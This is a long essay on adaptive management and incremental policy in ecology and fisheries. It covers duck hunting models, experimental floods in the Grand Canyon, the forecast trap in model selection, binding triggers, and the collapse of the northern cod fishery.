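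The managers' most important lesson may have been that they had the wrong objective. Johnson and Pine recount that managers came to see the largest sustainable harvest as a poor substitute for what the hunting community valued, which was taking part in hunting and enjoying it. This led them to re-examine their objectives, models and hunting rules, a process known as *double-loop learning*. Duck counts could not have revealed the mistake, because they only shifted the weights among four models that all served the same objective. The change has been slow, and the 2025 policy for mid-continent mallards still aimed to maximise the long-term harvest. Williams warns, however, that learning suffers if managers revise the set-up almost as often as they revise their actions.

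The yearly cycle has worked well despite late information. The Service now decides about three months earlier to allow more time for public comment, so it sets each season before seeing that year's survey. In simulations by Johnson and colleagues, this change made little difference to the average harvest or the number of ducks. They suggest this is because mallards recover well and the four season options differ little in how many ducks hunters kill. A more fragile population might not tolerate decisions made without the latest survey.

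Recent surveys have been worse. Split Reed's *Mallard Population Estimate Hits 33-Year Low* (2026) reports the latest count, yet Ducks Unlimited's *Waterfowl Season Outlook* expects the Service to recommend liberal seasons again for 2027–28. Speakers in the outlook considered drought and wetland loss far more important causes of the decline than current hunting. They may well be right, but seasons have been similar for so many years that duck counts alone are weak evidence of what a shorter season would do.

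Long-term changes in habitat also make old evidence less reliable, since a model that predicted well in the 1990s may predict poorly for a drier prairie. Runge and Ashander (2023) found that, in theory, managers of a rapidly changing system can do better by anticipating the changes than by assuming that the system will keep working as it does now. They would have to plan further ahead, but the Service could still revise the season every year.

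### Closing fishing grounds to find out why fish declined

Keith Sainsbury, a fisheries scientist at CSIRO, Australia's national science agency, led an experiment that was much more active. Foreign trawlers had fished the North West Shelf, off Western Australia, heavily since the early 1970s. Catches of valuable emperors and snappers fell, while threadfin bream and lizardfish, which sold for less, made up more of the catch. Sainsbury considered four explanations:

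1. Each group of fish was responding to fishing independently.
2. Emperors and snappers had kept the other fish in check, and fishing had removed that check.
3. The growing numbers of bream and lizardfish were suppressing the emperors and snappers.
4. Trawl nets had torn up the sponges and other seabed life that emperors and snappers depend on.

Past catch data were not enough to distinguish between these explanations, because fishing, fish numbers and the seabed had all changed together. But they had different implications for policy. If the nets were destroying habitat, a fishery using traps, which do much less damage to the seabed, could eventually be worth more than trawling. Sainsbury calculated in advance whether what managers would learn from an experiment could justify its cost. This step distinguishes active adaptive management from the passive form.

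Managers divided the area into zones, closed one to trawling in 1985 and another in 1987, and left a third open. Staggering the closures helped rule out other causes, since an unusually warm year would probably affect all the zones at once, whereas the effect of closing a zone should begin when trawling stops there.

Over the following years, emperors, snappers and small seabed organisms increased in the zone that closed first and declined in the open zone. This supported the habitat explanation, and managers then restricted trawling and developed a trap fishery. The evidence was limited because there were only three zones, each with its own history. Large sponges also grew back slowly, so a few years of monitoring could not show what a full recovery would look like.

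Closing a whole fishing ground is a large step, but managers could have reopened it at any time. Continuing to trawl was the smaller change in policy but risked damage that would take much longer to undo.

### The forecast trap

Learning can fail even when managers follow the whole cycle carefully. *The Forecast Trap* (Boettiger, 2022) simulates a fishery whose manager sets a catch limit each year, compares the next fish count with the predictions of two models, and updates the weight given to each model. A third model generated the simulated fish. Model 2 was close to the truth and forecast the stock well, while Model 1 forecast it badly but was right about the stock size at which the population grows most. The manager needed to know only that size, because the best long-run policy is roughly to keep the stock there and catch the yearly growth.

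Boettiger gave model 1 a starting weight of 99%. A single update moved nearly all of that weight to model 2, which led to too much fishing, and later counts kept supporting model 2. The fishery would have done better if the manager had ignored the evidence and kept the original weights. The value of learning was −58% of the fishery's value under model 1 alone. With 42 models to choose from, it was still −32%.

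A simplified example with invented numbers shows how this can happen. The table gives a stock's yearly growth at two sizes, in thousands of tonnes.

| Stock left after fishing | True growth | Model 1's forecast | Model 2's forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| 35 | 9 | 16 | 9 |
| 60 | 12 | 20 | 5 |

A manager who trusts model 2 keeps the stock at 35 and catches 9 a year, as that model predicts. Model 1 predicts a catch of 16 at that stock, so its weight falls to almost nothing. But a manager who followed model 1 would keep the stock at 60, which would yield 12 a year. Trusting model 2 therefore loses a quarter of the possible catch, even though every survey supports that model.

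The manager could discover the problem by letting the stock grow to 60. Model 2's forecast of 5 would then be far too low, and model 1's forecast of 20 would be too high by the same amount, so the weights alone would not lead the manager to the better policy. The manager would have to notice that both models had failed and look for a third, or notice that the catch had gone up.

In another of Boettiger's simulations, a manager had to choose a fixed level of fishing at the start to balance catches of herring and striped bass against the protection of cormorants. Using the model with the better forecasts, the manager achieved 38% of the best possible result. The model accurately predicted the steady decline that followed from its own recommendations, so the decline looked unavoidable. With a cruder model, whose forecasts were often well off, the manager came close to the best result.

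An earlier manuscript, *The Forecast Trap* (2021), gives two conditions under which the trap is possible: the true model is not among those being considered, and a different model can lead to the best policy. The first condition nearly always holds in ecology. Accurate forecasts offer little protection, because even a fairly simple model can reproduce past changes for entirely the wrong reasons, as Schindler and Hilborn point out in *Prediction, precaution, and policy under global change* (2015).

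Active adaptive management does not remove the danger by itself, because it assigns value to information that would shift weight among the models in the set, but none to discovering that the whole set is wrong. The duck managers had a warning when their weights failed to settle on one model. Managers in the trap get no such warning, because the weights settle quickly and the forecasts stay accurate.

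Simulations cannot show how often this happens in real fisheries, and Boettiger notes that managers rarely choose models by their forecasts alone. Managers can also reduce the risk by considering a wider range of models, occasionally trying an action that is not the best choice under any of them, or choosing a policy that gives acceptable results under many models. The southern bluefin tuna commission takes the last approach when it tests its catch formula under a range of assumptions. However, a policy that works tolerably under every model may not be the best under any of them, and trying an action that is not the best choice under any model may turn out badly.

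In Boettiger's simplest alternative, the manager raises the catch slightly if the stock has gone up and otherwise lowers it slightly, without using a forecast. This is close to Lindblom's method of small successive changes. Boettiger's rule works reasonably well for many kinds of fish population, though it is not optimal, and the manager does not have to decide which model is right.

Computers can learn more elaborate rules of the same kind. In 2023 Felipe Montealegre-Mora, Boettiger and colleagues trained a program by trial and error on a simulated fishery with three interacting species, without having it model how the species affect one another. The program found a harvest rule that outperformed two standard ones, one that keeps the remaining stock constant and one that keeps the fraction caught constant. But the rule could still fail in a real fishery that behaves differently from the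 simulation.

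## What adaptive management has achieved in practice

The duck-hunting programme and the trawling experiment on Australia's North West Shelf are unusual, because most plans for adaptive management never lead to an experiment. Carl Walters, who helped invent the method, took part in 25 attempts to plan it for rivers and coasts over about 20 years. In *Challenges in adaptive management of riparian and coastal ecosystems*, Walters (1997) counted seven that led to fairly large experiments, only two of which had adequate controls and replication.

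In two other cases, the planners could not find a practical experiment to run. The rest disappeared without a visible result or got stuck building ever more detailed models. At one workshop, an official called the planners' simulations "toy models" that "real models" should eventually replace. Walters doubted that more detail would help. A fish population model multiplies a chain of survival rates, so an error in any one carries through to the population estimate. A model that overestimates each of five survival rates by 10% will overestimate the number of surviving fish by 61%.

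Ten years later, Walters (2007) reached a similar verdict on about 100 cases in *Is Adaptive Management Helping to Solve Fisheries Problems?* Most had failed, in that no experimental programme ever began. Walters blamed three main problems: agencies lacked the resources for the extra monitoring, decision-makers would not admit uncertainty, and nobody took on the hard work of leading the programme.

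Reviews of published research give similar results. For *Evaluating the Efficacy of Adaptive Management Approaches* (2011), McFadden, Hiller and Tyre searched eight journals from 2000 to 2009 and found 96 articles that discussed adaptive management in some depth. Only 13 (14%) described managers who acted, monitored the outcome and used it in their next decision, or who improved a programme that already did so. Another 40 just suggested the method for some problem.

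McFadden and colleagues also compared two schools of adaptive management. One builds simple models around a particular decision, and 7 of its 23 articles (30%) reported putting the method into practice. The other first tries to reach a shared understanding of the whole ecosystem, and 5 of its 46 articles (11%) reported doing so. This fits Walters's complaint about endless modelling, although the numbers are small and the first school may have chosen easier problems.

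The largest literature search, *Adaptive management of biological systems* (Westgate, Likens and Lindenmayer, 2013), found 1,336 articles. Of these, 61 claimed to carry out adaptive management, and they described 54 separate projects. Half of the projects reported numerical results, and only 13 compared them with a model of how the system worked. Those 13 projects had a median length of eight years, which is short for studying a forest or a long-lived animal.

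These reviews count articles, so they may miss good programmes whose managers never wrote one. Westgate and colleagues also found 58 articles about projects that were just starting, and some of those projects may have matured since. Walters's counts do not depend on publication, but the first covers only projects that Walters joined. A bigger gap is that hardly anyone has compared adaptive management with the alternatives. Of 187 papers from 2009 that mentioned the method, 15 reported using it, and none of those assessed whether another approach would have worked better.

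### Experimental floods in the Grand Canyon

Glen Canyon Dam in northern Arizona began holding back the Colorado River in 1963. It traps more than 90% of the sand that used to enter the Grand Canyon, so the river wears away sandbars where people camp and young native fish shelter. For decades, the water it released from deep in its reservoir, Lake Powell, was also too cold for the humpback chub, a threatened native fish, to breed well in the main river. A 1992 law requires the Interior Department to protect the canyon when it operates the dam. Since 1997, a committee of agencies, tribes, states, electricity buyers and conservation groups has advised the department on experiments.

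In spring 1996 the Bureau of Reclamation, the federal agency that runs the dam, released a week-long flood to lift sand from the riverbed onto the banks. Sandbars grew, but scientists later found that much of the new sand had come from the lower parts of existing bars. They had expected sand from tributaries to build up on the riverbed between floods, but the river was carrying most of it away. The Bureau used this failed prediction to improve its policy, as adaptive management is meant to allow, and began timing floods to follow storms that had washed in fresh sand.

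Young rainbow trout survived unusually well after a flood in spring 2008, which was unwelcome because trout compete with young chub and sometimes eat them.

The floods have generally built up sandbars, but the amount of sand high on the banks is falling because high flows are infrequent, according to a February 2026 meeting summary (Bureau of Reclamation, 2026). A separate experiment, which adjusted flows to help insects breed, increased the number of caddisflies, according to the same summary.

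Chub numbers are strong, but the floods contributed little to that. As drought lowered Lake Powell, warmer water from near its surface began to pass through the dam, and the chub grew faster. The warmer water has also hurt the trout fishery and allowed smallmouth bass, which eat native fish, to spread below the dam. Managers cannot separate the effects of the floods from those of the warmer water by flooding half the canyon and leaving the other half alone. Westgate and colleagues point out that with one dam and one river, managers can only compare competing models of what should happen after each release.

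The Interior Department's 2016 plan for the dam sets out the types of flow that officials may try and the conditions that trigger a discussion of whether to try them. It deliberately has no fixed schedule of experiments. The Bureau of Reclamation's *LTEMP Experiments Update* (2026) quotes the plan's promise of an approach that is "responsive and flexible" instead of "prescriptive".

The last flood was in April 2023, according to the Bureau of Reclamation's *Glen Canyon Dam* page. In spring 2025, officials advised against another because a contractor was digging up a backwater where bass spawned and workers were relining the pipes that carry water around the turbines. azcentral's *Feds won't flood the Grand Canyon this spring* (2025) puts the cost of a flood at perhaps $1 million or $2 million in lost electricity. The Bureau then cancelled a flood planned for that autumn. A regional director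 blamed the government shutdown in a letter quoted in *Federal Water Tap, November 17, 2025* (Walton, 2025), while the Bureau's public notice cited "careful consideration of resources and downstream activities".

Slides from the Bureau of Reclamation (2026) show that conditions had met the trigger for a spring flood by February 2026. But in September, Walton (2026) reported in *At Glen Canyon Dam, Trump Administration Privileges Hydropower over Ecosystems* that the administration had decided against releases meant to benefit the canyon, even though the scientific thresholds for them had been met. The stated reasons changed from one decision to the next, and none was evidence that floods fail to build sandbars.

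The campaign against bass ended similarly. In 2024 and 2025 the Bureau mixed cool water from deep in the lake into the river to keep it at or below 15.5 °C, so that bass would not breed. The releases ran from July to November in the first year and from August to October in the second, when the target covered a shorter stretch of river. Bass reproduction stayed limited, but crews were also destroying a spawning site, so it is hard to say how much the cool water contributed. In 2026 the Bureau decided not to repeat the releases, citing "significant hydropower generation concerns" in an email obtained by the Associated Press (2026). The cool water has to bypass the turbines, and electricity distributors had complained that they were paying the whole cost of protecting the fish.

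The programme was still collecting information, but nothing obliged officials to act on it. In early 2026 its technical group agreed that chub were improving while sand, cultural sites and vegetation were declining (Bureau of Reclamation, 2026).

### Forests set aside for experiments

The Northwest Forest Plan began in 1994, after lawsuits over the northern spotted owl had stopped most logging in the old federal forests of Washington, Oregon and northern California. The plan covers about 10 million hectares. Its designers set aside about 600,000 of these as ten "adaptive management areas", where foresters and local people were supposed to test new ways of combining logging with conservation.

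Most of the areas produced few experiments. George Stankey and other researchers studied them in 2003 and found that agencies had given them too little money and support, and that the plan's protective rules left little room to try anything different. A forester who wanted to test whether thinning trees near a stream did harm might first have to show that it would not. The Blue River area of Oregon was one exception. Researchers and foresters there designed a logging plan around how often fire had historically burned each part of the landscape.

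Monitoring across the whole region was more useful. *Adaptive Management of Forest Ecosystems* (Bormann, Haynes and Martin 2007) concluded from the plan's first ten years that formal steps and a commitment to monitoring had worked better than setting land aside. The surveys showed, for example, that spotted owls kept declining even where the old forest was protected. One suspected cause was the barred owl, a larger competitor that had spread from eastern North America.

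Federal agencies eventually tested this by removing barred owls from some places and leaving them in others. David Wiens and colleagues reported in 2021 that spotted owl numbers almost held steady where crews had removed barred owls and fell by about 12% a year where they had not, a rate that halves a population in less than six years. The result was clear, but it came 27 years after the plan began, when many of the spotted owls had already gone.

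### Choosing problems that suit the method

In the 1980s, a regional power council adopted adaptive management for the Columbia River, where dams had badly damaged the salmon runs. Kai Lee, a social scientist who had served on the council, later concluded in *Appraising Adaptive Management* (1999) that the method had been more influential as an idea than as a way of learning about ecosystems. Lee thought it should begin only after the opposing sides had agreed on which questions to answer, but observed that people had not used it that way.

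After decades of lawsuits over the Missouri River, Congress authorised a committee of government, tribal and private representatives to advise on restoring it. Johnson and Pine report that independent scientific review built enough trust for adaptive management recommendations to move forward, but that some members also worked outside the committee to limit what the agencies could do. These members had little reason to compromise if they could get a better result elsewhere.

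Johnson and Pine want agencies to screen problems before they promise adaptive management. They draw seven questions from earlier federal guidance:

1. Does the decision-maker have legal authority over the problem?
2. Will the same kind of decision come up repeatedly?
3. Can the people affected compromise enough to agree on measurable objectives?
4. Can they list the possible actions?
5. Can scientists build plausible models and identify the uncertainties that affect the choice?
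6. Can monitoring track the system, test the predictions and measure progress?
7. Can managers change later decisions in response to what they learn?

A single "no" means the agency should consider another method. If each problem had an 80% chance of passing each test, and the tests were independent, only 21% would pass all seven. Some of the low success rate may therefore come from using adaptive management on problems that never suited it.

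The third question was a problem for the Columbia programme, and the seventh was a problem for the forest plan's experimental areas. But the answers can change after a programme starts. The Grand Canyon programme would have passed on the seventh question in the years after 1996, when officials changed the timing of floods because of what they had learned, but it probably would not pass today.

### What agencies reward

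According to Johnson and Pine, these failures are a predictable result of what institutions reward. A manager who runs an experiment must publicly admit uncertainty and take the blame if the experiment goes badly. Agencies tend to promote people who follow procedure and avoid conflict, so over time their leaders become less suited to experimenting.

A calculation with invented numbers shows how this can happen without anyone acting foolishly. Suppose an experiment costs 1 unit in its first year and, by improving management, yields a benefit of 0.3 units in each later year. Over ten years, the agency has a net gain of 1.7 units. A director who expects to leave after three years, and counts only the results up to then, sees a net loss of 0.4 units.

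Uncertainty also makes officials want a firm forecast. Johnson and Pine warn that institutions dealing with the bass invasion in the Grand Canyon may ask for a single prediction of how bad it will be and which measure will stop it. They would prefer officials to say in advance how each possible result would change what they do.

Johnson and Pine describe three levels of learning. In *single-loop learning*, managers adjust their actions according to results. In *double-loop learning*, they question their objectives, as the duck managers began to do. In *triple-loop learning*, people change the institutions that make the decisions. Most programmes reach the first level at best, and even the duck programme has not reached the third. A 2012 plan called for managing duck hunting and duck habitat together, but different authorities still run them.

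To address these problems, they recommend that agencies answer the seven questions in writing before calling a programme adaptive, and appoint a trained analyst with no policy agenda to coordinate the process. They also recommend that agencies record their predictions, actions and findings in each cycle, and give managers credit for changing course when the evidence calls for it.

Johnson and Pine based the argument on experience and selected cases and did not test it with data. *Understanding and overcoming obstacles in adaptive management*, a review of 65 papers on wildlife by Månsson, Eriksson and colleagues, gives it some support. Of the obstacles that had empirical backing, 73% concerned how the process was run, including money, staffing, leadership and relations between the people involved. Laws and institutional structures accounted for 14% and the ecosystem itself for 13%. But 11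 of the review's 16 types of obstacle concerned the process, so the process would have accounted for 69% even if every type had been mentioned equally often. How often researchers mention an obstacle is also a poor measure of how much damage it does.

Incentives cannot be the whole explanation either, because the duck programme has lasted for three decades inside a federal agency with much the same career pressures. One difference is that the Fish and Wildlife Service has to make a decision every year, because American law forbids duck hunting unless the government opens a season, and hunters will complain if it doesn't. At Glen Canyon, the dam keeps generating electricity if nobody approves a flood.

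### Adaptive plans as a way to postpone commitments

The legal scholar Holly Doremus has warned that agencies can use the promise of later adjustment to put off hard choices. For example, an agency might approve a project and promise to monitor its effects without saying what it will do if they are harmful. In *Adaptive Management in the Courts* (2010), J. B. Ruhl and Robert Fischman reviewed court rulings and found that agencies often practised a watered-down version of the method, which the article calls "a/m-lite".

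In 2007 a federal court in California rejected a plan to protect the delta smelt, a small fish threatened by the pumps that send water to farms and cities. The plan required a group of biologists to meet and consider recommendations when there were signs of danger to the fish, but it did not require anyone to pump less water.

Binding triggers are the usually proposed solution to this. The agency would commit in advance to a measurement, a level and an action, such as cutting water releases within 30 days if a fish count falls below 8,500. At Glen Canyon, conditions met a threshold but officials were still free to choose what to do, which shows why the trigger must bind. In November 2026, the Center for Biological Diversity gave notice that it intended to sue over the dam's operation. Its *Lawsuit Launched to Protect Threatened Fish in Grand Canyon* (2026) argues that the government is relying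 on "voluntary, uncertain and long-stalled measures" to protect the fish, and asks for enforceable ones. No court has yet ruled on this.

The U.S. Department of the Interior's *Interior Department Finalizes Plans for 2027-2028 Colorado River Operations* (2026) announces two-year operating guidelines within a ten-year framework for writing later ones. The short term lets officials respond quickly as the Colorado River dries out, but a protection that appears only in the guidelines is guaranteed for no more than two years.

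Binding triggers also have drawbacks. If a fish population is steady at 10,000 and yearly counts have a standard error of 1,000, a trigger set at 8,500 will go off by chance in about 7% of years, which gives an even chance of at least one false alarm in ten years. Waiting for two low counts in a row would make false alarms rare, but would delay the response to a real decline by a year. A strict trigger might also have sent a flood down the Grand Canyon in spring 2025, while workers were still repairing the pipes. Agencies can write exceptions into the rule, but they could also use those exceptions as excuses not to act.

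Managers can use a trigger and still learn. They can commit to a rule for several years and set a date to revise it, as the southern bluefin tuna commission does with its catch formula. The law would also have to require monitoring. California ordered an adaptive approach to its marine reserves, but Walters, in *New Paper Shows Participatory Adaptive Management Leads to Environmental Learning Outcomes*, saw little commitment to the monitoring needed to tell whether any reserve was working.

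### Limits that better management would not remove

In most of the recorded failures, managers did not carry out the method. Eighteen of Walters's first 25 cases never produced a large experiment, so we can't tell from them whether one would have helped. Where managers did run experiments, as with the floods and the barred owls, they often learned something useful. This is some evidence that the method works, although people probably choose to experiment where they expect to learn most. But few agencies manage to carry out the method, which makes it poor advice for the rest even if the theory is sound.

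Even a willing and well-funded agency would face some difficulties. For example, an inexpensive trial may be too small to reveal the effect that matters. When Walters and Hilborn proposed letting more sockeye salmon spawn throughout the Fraser River, government biologists offered to test the idea at one or a few spawning sites, which would have cost the fishing fleet much less. Walters and Hilborn objected that the main benefit might come from large runs spreading to abandoned sites. Pink salmon had already done this in the same river. A few thousand turned up in one upstream tributary in the early 1950s, and by the late 1980s several million were returning to the upper river.

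Experiments also cannot settle disagreements about values. Walters found that some of the deepest conflicts were among conservationists, because restoring a natural river can threaten an endangered species that has done well under the old management. Monitoring might show how many trout the Grand Canyon would lose for each additional chub, but trout anglers and people who want to save the chub could accept the same figure and still want different flows.

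Learning can also be too slow for a changing system. Månsson and colleagues describe how the barnacle goose went from threatened to superabundant in Europe within three or four decades. Farmers now complain of crop damage, but the law still protects the species so strictly that managers cannot set a target for reducing it. For the pink-footed goose, which hunters may shoot, several countries agreed on a target population and common quotas, and the population is now close to the target.

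## How a series of small steps can end in serious harm

Popper and Lindblom both favoured small steps partly because mistakes would be easy to correct. But a series of steps can end in serious harm even when each one looks sensible to the person who takes it. This can happen in four ways:

- *Threshold*: one more step of the usual size takes the system past a point where it changes abruptly.
- *Delayed effects*: the harm from one step appears only after several more steps.
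- *Accumulation*: many people each take a small step, and nobody decides the total.
- *Lock-in*: each step makes it more expensive to turn back or change direction.

All four can do more damage than a search that gets stuck, as in Callander's model, where voters are left with a mediocre policy but the search does not make it worse.

### A catch that is slightly too high

Suppose a fishing ground can hold at most 100 units of fish, and a stock of size N grows by 0.4N(1 − N/100) a year. Growth is slow when few fish are left to breed and slow again when the fish are crowded. It peaks at 10 units a year, when the stock is 50. The stock holds steady when the yearly catch, C, equals its growth, which gives a stable stock of

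N = 50 + √(2500 − 250C)

A manager starts with a catch of 8 and raises it by 0.5 at a time, letting the stock settle after each rise.

| Yearly catch | Stable stock | Fall since the last step |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | 72.4 | |
| 8.5 | 69.4 | 3.0 |
| 9 | 65.8 | 3.6 |
| 9.5 | 61.2 | 4.6 |
| 10 | 50 | 11.2 |
| 10.5 | None | |

A catch of 10.5 is more than the stock can replace at any size, so the fish must eventually run out. The stock falls slowly at first, from 50 to 49.5 after one year and 44.7 after ten. If each yearly survey has a standard error of 5 units, the downward slope of a trend line through the eleven surveys to that point would be only about 1.1 times its standard error, which is weak evidence of any decline. The stock is down to 36.6 after twenty years and 11.7 after thirty, and it disappears in the thirty-second year.

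Undoing the last step, by cutting the catch back to 10, does not save the fishery once the stock is below 50, because the stock then grows by less than 10 a year. Doing so after ten years would only extend the time until the stock dies out, from 22 years to about 44. A catch of 9.5 allows a recovery only while the stock is above 38.8, and the stock drops below that in the eighteenth year. By the twenty-sixth year, even the original catch of 8 is too high for the stock to recover.

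An incrementalist can fairly reply that a bold manager would have done worse, because raising the catch straight from 8 to 12 would have wiped out the stock in 23 years. The cautious manager also had a warning, because equal rises in the catch produced larger and larger falls in the stock.

The threshold in this example also comes from the fixed catch, and taking a fixed percentage of the stock instead would remove it. If the manager takes 20% of the stock each year, the stock settles at 50 and yields 10. If the manager overshoots and takes 21%, the stock settles at 47.5 and yields 9.98. Small steps are quite safe under this rule, provided the manager knows how many fish there are.

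### Harm that arrives late

A manager sees the warning in the table only by waiting for the stock to settle, and the wait gets longer as the catch approaches the threshold. The stock takes four years to cover half the distance to its new level after the catch rises from 8 to 8.5, but about 22 years after it rises from 9.5 to 10. A manager who raised the catch every year would find plenty of fish at each yearly review and would set the catch at 10.5 in the fifth year, with the stock at 68, only 6% below where it started.

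Robert Goodin and Ilmar Waldner argued in 1979 that thresholds and delayed effects are both problems for incrementalism. The result of one step is a poor guide to the next if most of its effects have yet to appear, or if the next step will have a different kind of effect. To know how long to wait and whether to expect a threshold, an official needs some of the theory that Lindblom had hoped to do without. Goodin later argued more broadly in *Political Theory and Public Policy* that theory can and should guide policy, disagreeing with those who would leave it to trial and error.

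Incrementalists can answer that a comprehensive planner needs the same theory and much more. The fishery manager only needs to know that growth peaks somewhere and that stocks respond slowly, not what the stock will be in thirty years. The manager can then wait longer between increases in the catch. The objection is therefore a better argument for adding some theory to small steps than for taking large ones.

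### Totals that nobody chooses

The fishery manager decides the total catch, but sometimes nobody decides the total. In 1966 the economist Alfred Kahn called what can happen then "the tyranny of small decisions". Residents of Ithaca, New York, chose trip by trip to travel by car, bus or plane, and the town lost its passenger trains. *Environmental Degradation and the Tyranny of Small Decisions* (Odum, 1982) reports that most of them would have preferred to keep the service. Kahn explains that a hundred consumers may each make a small choice and together cause a large change that they would have voted against (reprinted in Futility Closet, *A Closed Road*, 2016).

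William Odum, an environmental scientist, found the same pattern in the use of land and water. Connecticut and Massachusetts lost almost half their coastal marshes between 1950 and 1970 through hundreds of separate decisions to convert small tracts. In Florida, people added canals, roads, retirement villages and wells one at a time. Together, these reduced the flow of water into Everglades National Park and made droughts and fires worse.

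Suppose 1,000 people each own a plot of marsh. Draining a plot earns its owner $5,000 and costs each of the 1,000 owners $10 in flood damage. Each owner is $4,990 better off draining, whatever the others do. If they all drain, each gains $5,000 and loses $10,000.

Lindblom relied on injured groups to complain, but draining a single plot does nobody more than $10 of harm, so nobody has much reason to object to the next one. The remedy can still be incremental, since a legislature could phase in a charge of $10,000 a plot, which would stop the draining. But somebody has to have authority over the whole marsh. Odum wanted stronger agencies at the higher levels of government for this reason, though he doubted they would use their powers, because ruling on one tract is politically easier than planning for a coast.

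A large total loss of wetland does not prove that people made a mistake. Odum assumes that the public would have voted to keep the marshes, but cites no poll or vote. Some of the houses and wells may have been worth more than the wetland they replaced.

Gradual losses are also hard to notice. The fisheries biologist Daniel Pauly argued in 1995 that each generation of fisheries scientists treats the stocks at the start of its career as normal, which he called the *shifting baseline syndrome*. If a stock shrinks by 1.5% a year, a scientist who works for thirty years sees it fall by 36%. After three such careers in a row, about three-quarters of the fish are gone, but each scientist has seen a fall of only 36%.

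### Steps that are hard to take back

Robert Dahl and Lindblom listed reversibility among the advantages of incrementalism in 1953. *Assessing incrementalism* disputes this, because even small decisions create institutions, habits and supporters. Lindblom gave the example of a traffic engineer who relieves congestion with one-way streets. The engineer can change the signs back in a day, but shops and bus routes may already have moved to suit the new traffic, and shop owners and bus passengers will then resist the reversal.

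The objection also exposes a tension in Lindblom's case. He defended small steps partly because they add up to large changes, but the more they add up, the harder they are to reverse, even one at a time. Lindblom could reply that officials can often remedy a mistake without reversing it, as the engineer might by adding a turning lane and leaving the streets one-way. This works if some small change in a new direction helps, but it did not work for the fish stock once the stock was low enough.

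Climate policy can create a less obvious kind of lock-in, in which a government always takes the cheapest step and so runs short of time for the expensive ones. The usual economic model ranks ways of cutting emissions by cost and lets a government choose afresh each year how far up the list to go. *When starting with the most expensive option makes sense* (Vogt-Schilb, Meunier and Hallegatte, 2017) instead models a government that invests in clean equipment, such as power plants or metro lines, and must keep total emissions under a fixed ceiling. The equipment lasts for decades, and building it in a hurry costs more per unit because skilled workers and factories are scarce.

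An example with invented numbers shows why the order of steps matters. A country must cut emissions by 10 units within ten years and by a total of 30 within twenty. Buildings can cut 10 units and transport 20. Cutting x units in a year costs ½x² in buildings and x² in transport.

| Plan | Cost, years 1–10 | Cost, years 11–20 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Buildings first, then transport | 5 | 40 | 45 |
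| Both at a steady pace for twenty years | 11.25 | 11.25 | 22.5 |

Both plans meet the first target, and the cheapest-first plan meets it for less than half the money. But that plan leaves all of transport to the second decade, when the country must convert it at twice the pace and four times the yearly cost. Anyone judging the steady plan by the first target alone would think it wasteful, because the last unit it converts in transport each year costs four times as much as the last unit in buildings.

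Vogt-Schilb and colleagues found the same pattern using data from the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change. In their simulation, spending $25 to avoid a tonne of carbon dioxide in industry could be better than spending $15 to avoid a tonne in buildings, because industry costs more to convert and has more emissions to remove. The best plan spent $300 billion in the first year and cut emissions by less than 1 billion tonnes. The usual model spent $100 billion and cut 12 billion tonnes that year, about 40% of global emissions. No country could convert its buildings and power plants that fast. Because the usual model assumes they could, it makes putting off the difficult sectors look safe.

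In a summary on VoxEU, they call the numbers strictly illustrative, because the simulation stops in 2030 and its data predate large falls in the price of clean technology. Their argument also assumes that the government knows the final target. If the target might change, keeping options open has some value, as it did for the government deciding whether to build a dam. They advise working backwards from the long-term goal to find the steps that are urgent now. Planners have developed this idea into "pathways".

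### The collapse of the northern cod

The cod fishery off Newfoundland and Labrador suffered from several of these failures at once, as well as from bad measurement. *The Northern Cod Crisis* (Emery, 1992) reports that the catch was about 250,000 tonnes a year for a century before 1950. Foreign trawlers then helped to push it to 800,000 tonnes in 1968, and by 1978 it had fallen to 139,000. Canada took control of the waters out to 200 miles in 1977, and later aimed to catch about 16% of the fishable stock each year. A rule of this kind removed the threshold in the earlier example. As estimates of the stock rose, the quota rose from 135,000 tonnes in 1978 to 266,000 in 1984. An official task force in 1982 expected Canada's quota alone to reach 400,000 by 1987.

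The estimates were badly wrong. Harris (1990), in *Independent Review of the State of the Northern Cod Stock*, reported for a government panel that fishing had been killing cod at at least twice the intended rate since 1977. The stock had still grown until 1984, mostly because earlier years had produced many young fish. Scientists had only short runs of data, and fleets misreported their catches. Trawlers' catch rates were also a weak guide. They could stay high while the stock shrank, because cod gather to spawn and boats kept getting better at finding them. *Did over-reliance on commercial catch rate data precipitate the collapse* re-examines this last explanation and cautions that researchers have not confirmed every supposed lesson of the collapse with data.

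The inshore catch, mostly from small boats, fell from 113,000 tonnes in 1982 to 72,000 in 1986, while the offshore catch rose from 117,000 to 179,000. This was a warning, and inshore fishermen grew openly sceptical of the official estimates. Harris thought scientists might have listened if they had been less committed to the belief that their strategy was working. The fisheries minister set the 1988 quota at 266,000 tonnes, 10,000 more than the year before, and the Department of Fisheries and Oceans said in a statement that the decision took account of advice to be cautious.

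In January 1989, after better analysis, federal scientists advised a quota of 125,000 tonnes. To limit job losses, the minister set it at 235,000, making 22% of the cut they had asked for. A year later, Harris's panel called for the fishing mortality rate to be reduced urgently from 0.45 or more to 0.30, and then to 0.20. If other causes kill cod at a rate of 0.2, these rates mean catching about 33%, 24% and 16% of the fish each year. The minister refused a further cut for 1990 because of the hardship it would cause.

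| Year | Quota (thousand tonnes) | Catch (thousand tonnes) |
|---|---|---|
| 1988 | 266 | 269 |
| 1989 | 235 | 253 |
| 1990 | 199 | 219 |
| 1991 | 190 | 150 |
| 1992 | 120, then closed | |

The government cut the cod quota by 12%, 15% and 5% in successive years, while the spawning stock fell from about 400,000 tonnes to between 72,000 and 110,000 in four years, or roughly 30% a year. When a stock shrinks faster than its quota, a fleet that fills the quota takes a growing share of the remaining fish, so fishing pressure can rise even as the quota is cut. By 1991 boats could not find enough cod to fill the quota.

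In February 1992 the government cut the quota to 120,000 tonnes, still a smaller cut than a scientific panel had wanted. The Los Angeles Times' *Canada Slashes Cod Quota in Fishing Crisis* quotes the new minister, John Crosbie, as saying that the fishery had been in this position before and had recovered. In June an international scientific council suggested that 50,000 tonnes would be a wise limit. The government closed the fishery in July, expecting the closure to last two years. According to Owens's *Want to Save a Failing Fishery?*, the closure put 30,000 people out of work.

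Lock-in helps to explain why ministers moved so slowly. Harris's panel warned that everyone who receives a fishing licence, a plant licence or a loan for a boat expects enough fish to make it pay. Federal and provincial authorities gave these approvals separately, and each was a small decision. Walters and Maguire (1996), in *Lessons for stock assessment from the northern cod collapse*, add that optimistic long-term forecasts encouraged the industry to build too many boats and plants.

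### How much of the blame belongs to small steps

Bad data was mostly to blame until 1988. Nearly doubling the quota in six years was not cautious, but a government that believed the stock estimates had no obvious reason to stop raising it.

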